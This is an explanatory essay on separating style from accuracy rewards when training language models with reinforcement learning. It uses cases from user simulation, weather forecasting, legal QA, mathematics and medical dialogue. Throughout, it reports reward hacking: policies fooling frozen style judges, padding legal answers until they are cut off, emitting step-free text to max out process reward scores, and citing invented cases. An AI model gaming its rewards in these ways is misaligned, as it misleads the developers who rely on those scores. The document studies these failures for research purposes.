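# Keeping Style Rewards Out of Reinforcement Learning When a Model Must Sound Human and Get the Facts Right

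## What goes wrong when one reward scores both style and accuracy

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Many applications need a model that gets facts and numbers right and also sounds a certain way. Examples include weather forecasters, spoken assistants, models playing a fixed character, and simulated users in software tests. When the reward is simply an accuracy score plus a style score, the style score sometimes climbs while accuracy stalls or falls. Some developers respond by keeping style out of the reward and teaching it another way. This is a form of decoupled training, which covers any design in which the model learns style and accuracy from separate signals, stages, tokens or modules.

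Suppose a phone company trains a second language model to play the customer, so it can test its sales assistant before real callers use it. In one test call, the simulated customer's brief includes the price of its current plan, $49 a month. When the assistant asks about the price, the simulator has to give the right figure and sound like someone talking on the phone. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) explain why both matter in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. If the simulator omits or garbles facts from its brief, the assistant looks at fault for the simulator's error. Test results also may not carry over to real users if the simulator doesn't talk like them.

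### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and therefore to each possible answer. When researchers view the model in training this way, they call it the policy. Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs token by token. For the simulated customer, the examples would be transcripts of real calls. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an introduction to the field, describes SFT as mostly teaching format and language features. It attributes much of a model's style to a later stage, in which the model learns from people's preferences between answers. The newest method it lists is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

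A verifier is the program or rule that does the checking. For the phone customer, it could be a few lines of code that look for "$49" in the reply. Nobody can write such a program for "sounds like a real caller", so developers use a model instead. It may be an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade the reply, or a discriminator, which is a model trained to tell human text from machine text.

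A common reinforcement learning method for this work is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy answers the same prompt several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group. The result is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size. The sign depends on whether the answer scores above its group's average, which *CoRPO* (2025) stresses is different from whether it is correct. Many recipes also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy's token probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the distance between the two, so a larger β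 keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Definitions differ on whether the true objective must also get worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for training that raises the proxy score while the true objective gets worse. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines it more broadly, as a high predicted reward without a correspondingly high true value. Under the broader definition, a simulated customer that keeps sounding better but gets no more accurate about prices is a case of reward hacking.

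*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that imitates people who receive financial sales calls. The researchers fine-tuned a model on real call transcripts and then trained it with GRPO. The reward for each turn gave a weight of 0.30 to coherence, 0.30 to staying on the assigned business topic, 0.25 to natural spoken language and 0.15 to not repeating the previous reply. An LLM judge graded naturalness from 1 to 5, and the grade was rescaled to between 0 and 1. A reply that goes off topic therefore loses 0.30 but can regain as much as 0.25 by sounding natural.

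### Four answers about one price

To see how a sum like this affects the training signal, suppose the policy answers the price question four times. The verifier gives 1 for the right price and 0 otherwise, and a separate scorer rates style. Answer A, "The monthly price of my current plan is $49", is right but stiff, and scores 0.2 for style. Answer B, "It's $49 a month right now", is right and a little looser, and scores 0.5. Answer C, "Uh, like thirty-nine bucks? Something like that", could pass for a real caller but is wrong, and scores 0.9. Answer D, "My current plan is priced at $59 per month", is wrong and stiff, and scores 0.1.

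If the reward is accuracy plus twice the style score, the four rewards are 1.4, 2.0, 1.8 and 0.2, with a mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.70. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives its advantage. The table shows these advantages beside those for other style weights.

| Answer | Accuracy | Style | Advantage, accuracy alone | Style weight 1 | Style weight 2 | Style weight 3 |
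|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, stiff) | 1 | 0.2 | +1.00 | +0.53 | +0.07 | −0.18 |
| B (right, looser) | 1 | 0.5 | +1.00 | +1.10 | +0.93 | +0.77 |
| C (wrong, natural) | 0 | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.05 | +0.64 | +0.98 |
| D (wrong, stiff) | 0 | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.58 | −1.65 | −1.56 |

At a style weight of 2, training reinforces the wrong price in C about nine times as strongly as the right price in A. The update as a whole still favours correct answers, since the advantages of the two correct answers add up to about +1.00. Under accuracy alone they add up to +2.00, so adding the style reward makes the push toward correct prices about half as strong, and part of the update makes "thirty-nine bucks" more likely.

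At a weight of 3, the correct answer A gets a negative advantage, so training makes the model less likely to produce it. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, describe the same possibility in automated theorem proving, where a valid proof can score below its group's average because it does poorly on a secondary quality such as brevity. They report that leading theorem provers avoid this problem by rewarding only correctness, and so give up the chance to train for conciseness or elegance.

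Keeping the style weight low helps only when the group contains both right and wrong answers. In the table's example, the wrong answer C no longer gains at a weight of 1. But suppose all four replies state a wrong price and their style scores stay the same. If only accuracy is rewarded, all four rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Under the summed reward, the accuracy part is the same for every reply and drops out, so the advantages come from style alone: −0.72, +0.24, +1.53 and −1.04. The most natural-sounding wrong answer gets the large positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the style weight, so these advantages are the same whether the weight is 2 or 0.01. (Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator, but it matters only for extremely small weights.)

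All-wrong groups are common when the task is hard. A policy that states the right price one time in ten will get every answer wrong in about 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. An experiment in speech synthesis shows what can happen when only style is left in the reward. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) trained a speech model to deliver lines in character, using one reward for delivery and one for getting the words right. Without the reward for the words, the model learned to end its utterances with fixed, repetitive, meaningless sounds that scored well for style.

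Normalising the scores differently does not solve the problem either. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them, because ordinary GRPO can give identical advantages to quite different combinations of scores. With equal weights on the four original answers, this method gives +0.28 to the stiff correct answer A and +0.53 to the natural wrong answer C, before a final rescaling that does not change their order. Style counts for more here than in the plain sum with a weight of 1, because normalising stretches the narrower range of style scores to match that of accuracy.

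### The argument for leaving style out

The general case against a summed reward goes beyond one lucky choice of numbers. It has three premises.

1. Style scorers are imperfect proxies for the style that developers want.
2. A policy can raise its style score more cheaply than it can become more accurate.
3. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward the cheaper gain in total reward.

If all three hold, training on a summed reward will tend to raise the style score while lowering accuracy, and the higher score may not even reflect better style. Taking style out of the reward removes the incentive to sacrifice accuracy for it.

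The evidence that style scorers are unreliable is fairly strong. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on emotionally aware chat models, found that leading language models had trouble telling human sentences from machine-written ones, and that training on a "humanlike" classifier score led to severe reward hacking. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that off-the-shelf judges systematically underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose, so a policy trained on their grades would learn to write worse. Gul and colleagues found that poor style rewards made a simulator's conversations less natural than having no such reward. They counted a conversation as natural if at least one of three detectors rated it more likely human than not. The simulator passed 42.0% of the time when trained without a naturalness reward, compared with 11.3% with a discriminator trained once and then frozen, and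 14.0% and 24.5% with two kinds of LLM judge.

Verifiers are also proxies: code that only looks for "$49" would accept a reply that lists every price from $1 to $100. But a developer can read the code, find the flaw and fix it, which is much harder to do with a judge's taste.

The most direct comparison of how easily models learn style and accuracy comes from program repair. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix bugs, using human programmers' fixes as examples. Models that learned from those examples by SFT, or from a discriminator's score alone, picked up the human habit of making small edits but struggled to fix more bugs. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the size of an edit is visible in every example, while its correctness is only implicit.

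Raising a style score can be easier than improving the style itself. The best simulator that Gul and colleagues trained stayed far behind real users in naturalness, passing 71.8% of the time against 100% for real conversations. But against a frozen discriminator, the simulator learned to satisfy it within 75 training steps by writing fewer, longer messages. The premise that style rewards are easy to earn therefore depends on the scorer being imperfect, because a more faithful scorer takes more work to satisfy.

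Training's shift toward the easier reward is clearest when that reward measures something simple, such as length. Liu and colleagues rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length score reached its maximum within roughly the first 100 steps, and correctness dropped over the same period. They then tried to prioritize correctness by lowering the weight on length. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained using GRPO, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME competition problems by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Length is a limited proxy for style, but the experiment is evidence against the natural objection that choosing the weights carefully would be enough.

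*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on a small budget, describes a longer collapse. Verma trained an agent to answer questions using a search tool. The reward added a score for correctness (word overlap with the reference answer) to one for grounding (drawing on the retrieved text), and subtracted penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Exact match on held-out questions averaged about 26.8% around step 500. By step 1,000 it had fallen to about 19.9%, even though the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding measure stood near 88%. The run broke down at step 1,302 with overlong, truncated outputs, and doubling the length limit did not prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

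Verma blames how the reward is summed, because every component adds to the total whether or not the answer is right, and argues that it is easier to look like a good agent than to be a correct one. The extra terms in this reward concern conduct more than tone, so the case supports the argument about easy gains more than any claim about style. It also fits a general remark in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) that each added reward component gives the policy something else to exploit.

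A developer who keeps the summed reward may not be able to rely on the KL penalty to prevent abuse, because a heavier penalty can also limit learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested a heavier penalty on coding tasks where the model could cheat by defining its own test function. Cheating went down, but the penalty also prevented most learning, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt.

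The weakest step in the argument is from "style scorers are imperfect" to "leave them out". Gul and colleagues got their 71.8% from a summed reward that included naturalness, with the whole sum multiplied by a basic quality check. Unlike in the failed versions, they retrained the discriminator every 25 steps, so the simulator could not rely on one trick to fool it. Task coverage also rose, from 76.0% after SFT to 88.0%. A summed reward can therefore work when the scorer is updated as the policy changes, and the case for excluding style is strongest for developers whose scorer is a fixed classifier or a prompted judge.

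### What is not rewarded may drift

The main worry about excluding style from the reward is that reinforcement learning on accuracy alone still changes style. Of the four answers, A and B both get +1 under accuracy alone, so nothing favours B's looser phrasing, and the most natural answer happened to be wrong. Multiplying each answer's advantage by its style score and adding the results gives 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.3. The total is negative, so to a first approximation this update lowers the policy's average style score. If casual phrasing tends to go with vague or mistaken prices, accuracy training will make casual phrasing less common.

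Gul and colleagues saw a drop of this kind. Their simulator passed the naturalness test 68.2% of the time after SFT and 42.0% after reinforcement learning without the naturalness reward. Their recipe includes a KL penalty, but a light one (β = 0.001). Damani and colleagues found that models rewarded only for passing unit tests rewrote whole functions, even though the prompt told them not to. Those models had skipped SFT on the human fixes, so the result shows that a human editing style does not emerge from the unit-test reward alone, but it is weaker evidence about whether a learned style survives.

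*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites earlier work in which an accuracy-only reward drove the language consistency of a small model's reasoning to zero. Adding a reward for consistency repaired it without reducing accuracy. This counts against excluding every style reward. But a program can check which language a text is in, so the concern about unreliable scorers hardly applies here, and it is unsurprising that this reward did no harm.

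Training on accuracy alone can also fail to produce an accurate model. When Verma removed every term except correctness from the search agent's reward, the agent began to spam the search tool and the run collapsed. Verma stopped it at about step 600, well before the point where the run with the summed reward broke down. Some of the terms that invite reward hacking evidently also keep the policy's behaviour stable, so a developer who removes them needs another way to stabilise it.

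### Where to put the separation

Developers can separate style from accuracy at several points. They can split training into stages, teaching style through SFT and then running reinforcement learning on accuracy alone. They can also separate the two by token. For a spoken assistant, *Towards More Expressive Spoken LLMs* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes one advantage for the words and another for the voice, and applies each only to tokens of its own kind. *JEPA-Reasoner* (2025) divides the work between modules, freezing the network that reasons while a separate "talker" network learns to put the result into words. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) works on the preference data, finding the pairs of answers that differ only in style and using them to cancel the style signal in the rest.

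Splitting the reward does not always keep the effects of each part separate. *HiPLEX* (2026) describes a method for speech models that applies timing rewards and meaning rewards to different parts of the model's output distribution, but notes that training either part can still affect the other because they share parameters.

The alternative is a gated reward, which keeps style in the reinforcement learning reward but counts it only when the answer passes a correctness check. The caller who wrongly says "thirty-nine bucks" gets no reward for sounding natural, while "It's $49 a month right now" still scores higher than a stiffer version of the same fact.

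## Weather forecast discussions trained on register and temperature together

*AFDBench* (2026) is a benchmark for language models that write forecast discussions in the style of the US National Weather Service. The paper also reports training a model on the task with a reward that added points for writing like a professional forecaster to points for matching the weather data. The style score nearly doubled, while one accuracy score improved a little and the other stayed flat. The reward and the data suggest a simpler explanation for the flat score than the model pursuing style at the expense of accuracy.

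### The task and its three scores

In an Area Forecast Discussion, a local weather office explains the thinking behind its forecast. The National Weather Service's *AFD* glossary entry calls for plain language or "proper contractions", and forecasters use contractions heavily. In the National Weather Service's *Area Forecast Discussion* (2026) for Boston on 16 February, a "mid-level shortwave trough drops southward" and brings "weak WAA" (warm air advection, an inflow of warmer air). A model has to learn this style and also get the weather right.

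The benchmark has 7,732 discussions by forecasters at 13 offices, covering four months and seven climate regions. The developers paired each one with structured data from WeatherNext 2, Google's AI weather model. The language model receives the data and writes a discussion, which gets three scores:

- Style-Align measures how well the text keeps to the agency's professional vocabulary.
- Input-Grounding measures how faithful the text is to the weather data in the prompt.
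- Met-Align measures numerical accuracy against the discussion that the human forecaster wrote.

The two accuracy scores use different standards, so a model can repeat its input perfectly and still disagree with the forecaster. *AFDBench* reports that three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, none trained on the task, all scored about 0.33 for style, 0.88 for grounding and 13% for Met-Align.

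In the training experiment, which they reported in August 2026, the developers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 6,699 discussions from 11 offices. They tested it on 1,033 discussions from the other two offices, Boston and Morristown, Tennessee. They used SFT first and then GRPO, with four drafts per prompt and 3,349 updates.

### How the reward adds up

The reward has three terms. A program computes all of them by searching the draft for numbers, words and section markers, so the model cannot earn reward by exploiting an LLM judge's errors.

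| Term | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.0 if the closest temperature in the draft is within 3°F of the input, 0.5 if within 10°F, otherwise 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Large-scale ("synoptic") weather | 0.4 for naming the input's wind direction, 0.3 for matching its pressure, 0.3 for matching its thickness (the depth of a layer of air, which indicates how warm the layer is) | 1.0 |
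| Format and vocabulary | 0.3 for the section divider "&&", 0.2 for the heading ".SHORT TERM", 0.05 for each term from a list of professional vocabulary, up to 0.3 | 0.8 |

The total is a plain sum with no further weights, so a perfect draft gets 2.8 points, and 0.8 of them are for style.

Suppose the input temperature is 34°F. One draft gives 34°F, the right wind direction and the right pressure, but gets the thickness wrong. It has no section markers and only two listed terms, so it scores 1.0 for temperature, 0.7 for the other weather details and 0.1 for style, a total of 1.8. Another draft gives 41°F and does equally well on wind and pressure, but has both markers and six listed terms. It scores 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.0, so GRPO will favour it over the draft with the correct temperature.

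Style can make up for a moderate temperature error but not a large one, because a temperature more than 10°F off loses 0.9 points, more than the format term can add.

Training also gives the model little incentive to trade temperature accuracy for register. The right temperature is in the prompt, and typing "&&" doesn't make it any harder to copy. A policy can earn nearly all of both rewards, whereas the two goals conflict for a simulated caller who has to sound vague and state an exact price.

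The vocabulary points are more worrying, because many professional terms are also claims about the weather. A writer who adds "trough" to sound like a forecaster also forecasts a trough. The reward gives points for a listed term whether or not the input supports it, and the accuracy components check only temperature, wind, pressure and thickness. In *SynopticBench*, Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal (2026) report that their fine-tuned model made this kind of error, describing a trough in the southeastern United States when the forecaster had described a ridge, the opposite pressure pattern. Standard measures of text similarity barely distinguished this discussion from one that had the pressure pattern right.

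The temperature check is also lenient. It scores only the temperature in the draft that is closest to the input, so a discussion with a high for today, a low for tonight and a high for Wednesday gets full marks if any one of the three is within 3°F.

### Why one accuracy score stayed flat

On the two held-out offices, GRPO raised Style-Align from 0.318 to 0.619 and Input-Grounding from 0.881 to 0.940. Met-Align stayed near 14%. The developers attribute this lack of improvement to the input, which describes the weather at a single point in time, but a forecast discussion covers several days.

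The human texts make this explanation convincing because they contain numbers that no model, however it was trained, could reliably work out from one snapshot. The Boston discussion forecasts highs in the mid to upper 30s on Monday, in the low 40s through midweek, and then in the 30s again with lows in the 20s. It gives a 30–60% chance of three inches of snow near a front on Wednesday. The National Weather Service's *Area Forecast Discussion* (2026) for Morristown on 2 February ends with a table of 16 temperatures for four places, ranging from 19°F to 54°F.

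Three different untrained models all scored about 13%, and many hours of reinforcement learning changed that figure by about a point. This is also what we would expect if the missing information sets the limit.

Results from a related project suggest that this kind of score can rise when the model has the information. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) trained models to write national forecast discussions after using code to look up weather data, including the actual weather on the days being forecast. Their main accuracy measure compares individual claims in the generated report with those in the human one. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 67% when scored by the LLM judge that supplied the reward, and by 24% and 60% when scored by two judges not used in training.

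The reward in that project had no term for professional vocabulary, but we can't attribute the improvement to that because the models, tools, data and accuracy measure also differed. The researchers didn't score register, so we can't tell from their results what happened to it.

Another reason for the flat score is that no term in the AFDBench reward directly rewards Met-Align. The temperature term compares the draft with the input data, never with the forecaster's text. GRPO was therefore training the model to do well on something close to Input-Grounding, and Input-Grounding rose.

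Length may also have played a part. The developers capped each draft at 512 tokens during GRPO, which is somewhat under 400 words of ordinary English. The main discussion section of the Boston text runs to more than 500 words, not counting the sections on aviation and shipping. A shorter text has less room for the numbers a forecaster would include.

### What the other two scores can show

The style score rose by 0.301 and the grounding score by only 0.059, but grounding had much less room to improve. If both scores have a maximum of 1, training closed about 44% of the gap between the starting score and the maximum for style, and about half of it for grounding.

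This isn't reward hacking in the strict sense that Wang and colleagues use, because neither accuracy score got worse. It may be under the broader definition, if the style score rose without a matching improvement in style, and there is some reason to suspect that it did. Style-Align measures professional vocabulary, which the reward also scores, so the test is close to what the model was trained to do. A text can earn all the vocabulary points by using six listed terms, even if it doesn't read like a forecaster's work.

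The format points have a more obvious flaw, which is that they reward a layout some offices had already dropped. According to the National Weather Service's *AFD Format Change Dec2025* (2025), the Boston office replaced its chronological layout on 15 December 2025 with one that opens with "Key Messages" about likely hazards. The National Weather Service announced the same change for Philadelphia, another office in the benchmark, from 6 January 2026. The Morristown discussion of 2 February also uses the new layout. The benchmark's texts date from January to April 2026, so the reward gave 0.2 points for a ".SHORT TERM" heading that neither the Boston nor the Morristown discussion contains. A model that learned to add the heading would score higher while writing less like the forecasters it was supposed to imitate.

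High similarity to professional text is also weak evidence that a model got the weather right. Higgins and colleagues tested a baseline that reused a random real discussion from the same office and month of the year. It scored 0.163 on METEOR, a standard measure of word overlap, slightly above their best fine-tuned model at 0.160. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they hadn't fine-tuned, had the lowest scores on three other similarity measures but the highest score from an LLM judge told to focus on meteorological accuracy.

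The improvement in grounding is more informative because it shows that a summed reward with style terms can make a model more faithful to its data, at least when that mostly means copying a few values. But the style terms may still have reduced accuracy. The developers report scores for the untrained model, the model after SFT and the model trained on the full reward, but none for a model trained without the format and vocabulary points. Without those points, grounding might have reached 0.97, or it might have stopped at 0.94 anyway.

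### Why fine-tuning changed nothing

SFT changed none of the three scores, so although the model went through SFT before GRPO, the experiment isn't informative about teaching style first and then rewarding accuracy alone. The developers blame quantisation (storing the model's weights at low precision to save memory) and the short training, a single pass through the data in about two hours. They list longer SFT at full precision as future work.

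Quantisation can't be the whole explanation, because the GRPO stage changed the style score a great deal with the same 4-bit precision and the same size of adapter (a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed). But GRPO ran for about 17 hours, so the short training is a more plausible cause.

Even so, one pass over a dataset of this size can be enough. In *WeatherSyn*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model for one pass on 6,344 reports drawn from the same kind of forecast discussion. The model scored 0.43 on BLEU-1, which measures how many of a text's words also appear in the reference. Two versions of the same base model, trained on other weather datasets plus 100 of these reports, scored 0.19 and 0.17. The task was easier in one respect, because the prompt listed the topics to cover for each day.

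Small adapters can also work. Higgins and colleagues used even smaller ones and improved both text similarity and the placement of weather systems in all four models they tested, although they had 457,230 training examples. SFT's failure in the AFDBench experiment looks like a problem with that particular run, so it is weak evidence that SFT can't teach the register.

Zheng and colleagues further fine-tuned their model on varied but accurate wordings, then trained it on pairs of its own reports, chosen only by how well the claims matched the human text. BLEU-1 went from 0.43 to 0.44, so the model kept the wording it had learned. The overall claim score stayed at 0.59, but experts reviewing LLM rankings put the model's reports first for factual consistency 29% of the time, up from 17%. This result only mildly supports the staged design, because preference training on a fixed set of pairs gives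 a model fewer chances to drift than GRPO does.

### The comparison that would decide it

A decisive test would start every run from the same model, one that SFT has clearly taught the register, and supply weather data for the whole forecast period so that the accuracy scores can change. One run would use the full reward, and another would omit the format and vocabulary points. A third could count those points only when the draft gets the temperature and wind direction right, to test the gated design. Each run needs several repeats, since a small difference between single runs could be chance.

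The accuracy reward would have to be finer-grained than the current one. Without the style points, the remaining terms can take only a few values, so the four drafts in a group will often tie, and the model will learn nothing from those groups. A run without style points could then fall behind because its reward was too coarse, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that style points help accuracy.

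Unlike the temperature term, the claim-by-claim measure that Yu and colleagues use would penalise an invented trough if the human report contradicted it. An LLM judge splits the generated and human reports into separate claims and labels each one as supported, refuted or neutral according to the other report. Precision is the share of generated claims that the human report supports, leaving out the neutral ones, and recall is the share of human claims that the generated report supports. The score is the harmonic mean of the two.

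The measure is still noisy. When three meteorologists labelled the same 100 claims, each pair agreed on only 46% to 57% of them, and the judge used in training matched the majority label on 63%. The final test should therefore include human forecasters comparing whole discussions, without knowing which run produced them, and rating accuracy and register separately.

If the run without style points were more accurate, then including them in the summed reward would have measurably reduced accuracy on this task. If accuracy were the same and forecasters preferred the writing of the model trained on the full reward, there would be no good reason to remove the style points.

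## Rewards for how an answer looks, in law, mathematics and medicine

Most of the forecasting reward was for accuracy, and neither accuracy score fell. Researchers in law and mathematics instead trained models on rewards that did not depend on the final answer. Both kinds of reward rose steeply, but the legal model mostly stopped giving answers, and the mathematical models almost never gave a correct one. A medical project that rewarded both empathy and accuracy had a milder version of the problem.

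### Legal essays with no answer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests. The questions covered subjects such as hearsay, jurisdiction and consumer contracts. They prompted the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

The reward paid only for sounding like a lawyer:

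reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

Each feature is a count, measured in standard deviations above or below the untrained model's average and capped at 3 in either direction. The formula doesn't measure whether the response is correct or whether it contains an answer.

The researchers trained the model with GRPO on 476 questions and tracked its progress on another 84. Their main results come from a separate set of 320.

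| Measure on the 320 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of the questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The share of responses in the required format fell by 0.791. A response with no answer counts as wrong, so this fall accounts for the entire drop in overall accuracy.

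Responses were limited to 256 tokens in training and testing, but the length term rewarded longer responses up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. The policy could therefore always increase its reward by writing more, until it hit the limit. In the training logs, the average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 over the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256. The answer was supposed to come last, so it was the part that got cut off.

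In one example about a contract clause, the untrained model correctly replied "Answer: Yes". The trained model wrote 203 words explaining the clause, without citations or jargon, but never answered the question.

Length had the smallest weight of the three features. One standard deviation was roughly 67 words, so going from the original average to 193 words added only about 0.4 to the reward. That was enough to make responses longer because no term in the reward favored shorter ones. Citations and jargon also take up words, so rewarding them would have pushed responses toward the limit too.

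Sahoo and Shenk call the result strategic abstention, and offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under such a reward. The proof assumes that responses with answers tend to be shorter. But if there is room at the end of a long essay, adding "Answer: Yes" slightly raises the reward, because it makes the response longer. The reward increases with length and doesn't otherwise depend on whether the response answers the question. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish a learned reluctance to answer from answers that the limit cut off. Cut-off answers seem the more likely explanation, because most responses ended at or near the limit. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right.

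The rise in accuracy among answered questions, from 55.6% to 65.7%, is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. The 65.7% figure is based on about 35 answers, 23 of them correct, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%. On the 84-question set, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20%, or one correct answer out of five.

Three of the 16 tasks also supplied 24 of the trained model's 35 answers, so the questions it answered weren't a representative sample. Weighting the untrained model's accuracy on each task by the number of answers the trained model gave there produces an overall accuracy of about 59%. So part of the apparent improvement comes from which questions the trained model still answered.

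The KL penalty did not prevent any of this, although its coefficient (β = 0.02) was 20 times the one Gul and colleagues used for their simulated customers. Accuracy on the 84 questions dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45. At step 45 the policy's measured distance from the original model was only 0.007, so the penalty was less than 0.0002, while the reward rose by about 2 points over the whole run.

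Sahoo and Shenk also checked whether the citations looked plausible. Their program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses to the 84 questions. All 12 passed, but the test only required each party's name to have at least three characters. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, which suggests a memorised pattern, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Adding this check to the reward would have changed nothing. Looking up each case in a legal database would at least remove the reward for inventing one.

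### High scores for wrong mathematics

Counting citations is a crude way to judge legal work, and a model could exploit it. Process reward models are a more serious attempt to measure quality. They are trained to score each step of a solution, so a policy can get useful feedback even when its final answer is wrong. Their scores are meant to reflect sound reasoning, but can also be affected by style, like those of reward models trained on people's preferences.

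In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used process scores as the only reward in GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. They tried two different scorers, and the policy exploited a different weakness in each.

The first scorer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Skywork, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and its score for the last step was the reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 as the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

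The other scorer, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, checks each step of a reply for mistakes, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. By then the policy answered every problem with the same sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mathematics and therefore no mathematical mistakes.

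The experiment shows that a policy can get nearly the maximum reward from these scorers with almost no correct answers. It doesn't show that the process reward prevented the model from learning to solve the problems, which are very hard for such a small model. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained the same starting model on other competition problems using a verifier, and it still got none of the 2024 AIME problems right.

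### Separating style from content by rephrasing

Tiwari and colleagues then tested how much of the increase under the Skywork scorer came from style by rewording solutions without changing their mathematics. The score should fall if the policy has learned phrases that the scorer rewards, but change little if it has learned better reasoning.

The test used problems from the 2025 AIME, which were not in the training set, and had three steps.

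1. The untrained policy wrote solutions, which got an average score of 0.246.
2. The trained policy wrote solutions, which averaged 0.641. Training had therefore raised the score by 0.395.
3. The researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions and scored them again. The average was 0.472.

The kind of rewrite they used changes "Compute the sum of the first three terms" to "Add the initial three numbers together" without changing the sum.

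Rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of the increase, and the researchers attribute this part to style. They attribute the remaining 0.226 (57%) to content.

In an earlier test, the researchers rephrased ordinary solutions, and the average score changed by only −0.02 with a larger Skywork scorer and −0.01 with the Qwen scorer. The drop of 0.169 is much bigger, which suggests that rephrasing alone doesn't explain it and supports their interpretation.

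But they didn't report that check for the small Skywork scorer used in the three-step test, which is much easier to fool than the larger version. When they added 100 specially chosen tokens to flawed solutions, the small scorer's average rose from 0.305 to 0.924, while the larger one's rose from 0.320 to 0.377. The check would require rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions and scoring them with the small scorer. If those scores also fell noticeably, the style share would be smaller than 43%.

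It could also be larger, because a rewrite that changes the wording can leave the number of steps, their order and the general appearance of thoroughness intact, and the scorer may reward those too. The part that survived shouldn't be read as an improvement in correctness, because accuracy during training never got above 4%.

In their own experiments, Agrawal and colleagues found similar signs when they compared wrong answers with high process scores to wrong answers with low ones. The high-scoring answers were usually longer, had more steps, and used certain stylistic and structural words more often.

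They also scored the finished policies with a second process reward model that was not used in training. A policy trained only on process scores averaged 0.508 on the scorer used in its training but 0.033 on the other. A policy trained with their method, which also uses a verifier, averaged 0.201 and 0.142. Both policies answered correctly less than 2% of the time in this test, so the first policy's much higher score on the training scorer did not come from more correct answers. Developers could run the same check on a style score, although a second scorer may have the same biases as the first.

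### Sympathy in place of information

In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to question simulated patients and reach a diagnosis. The reward for each of the model's turns came from an LLM judge, which rated the turn from −5 to +5 on eight qualities. Of these, safety, reasoning and medical accuracy each had a weight of 1.0, while empathy and humility each had 0.5. A separate reward at the end of the conversation depended on whether the diagnosis was correct.

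The researchers read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day during training. Early on, they saw the model repeat empathetic statements that raised its empathy score but contained little information. They describe these cases as minor and don't say how many there were.

They credit the reward's mix of weights and its set of vetoes with correcting this. If the judge gives a turn a negative score for safety, the reward for that turn is −1.0, whatever its other scores. If safety is acceptable but reasoning or medical accuracy is negative, the reward is −0.75. Turns that pass these checks get the weighted average of all eight scores, which can be at most 1.

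Suppose a turn scores +5 on everything except medical accuracy, where it scores −1 for a small error. Its weighted average would be about 0.81, which would make it one of the best-rewarded turns in training, but the veto lowers its reward to −0.75.

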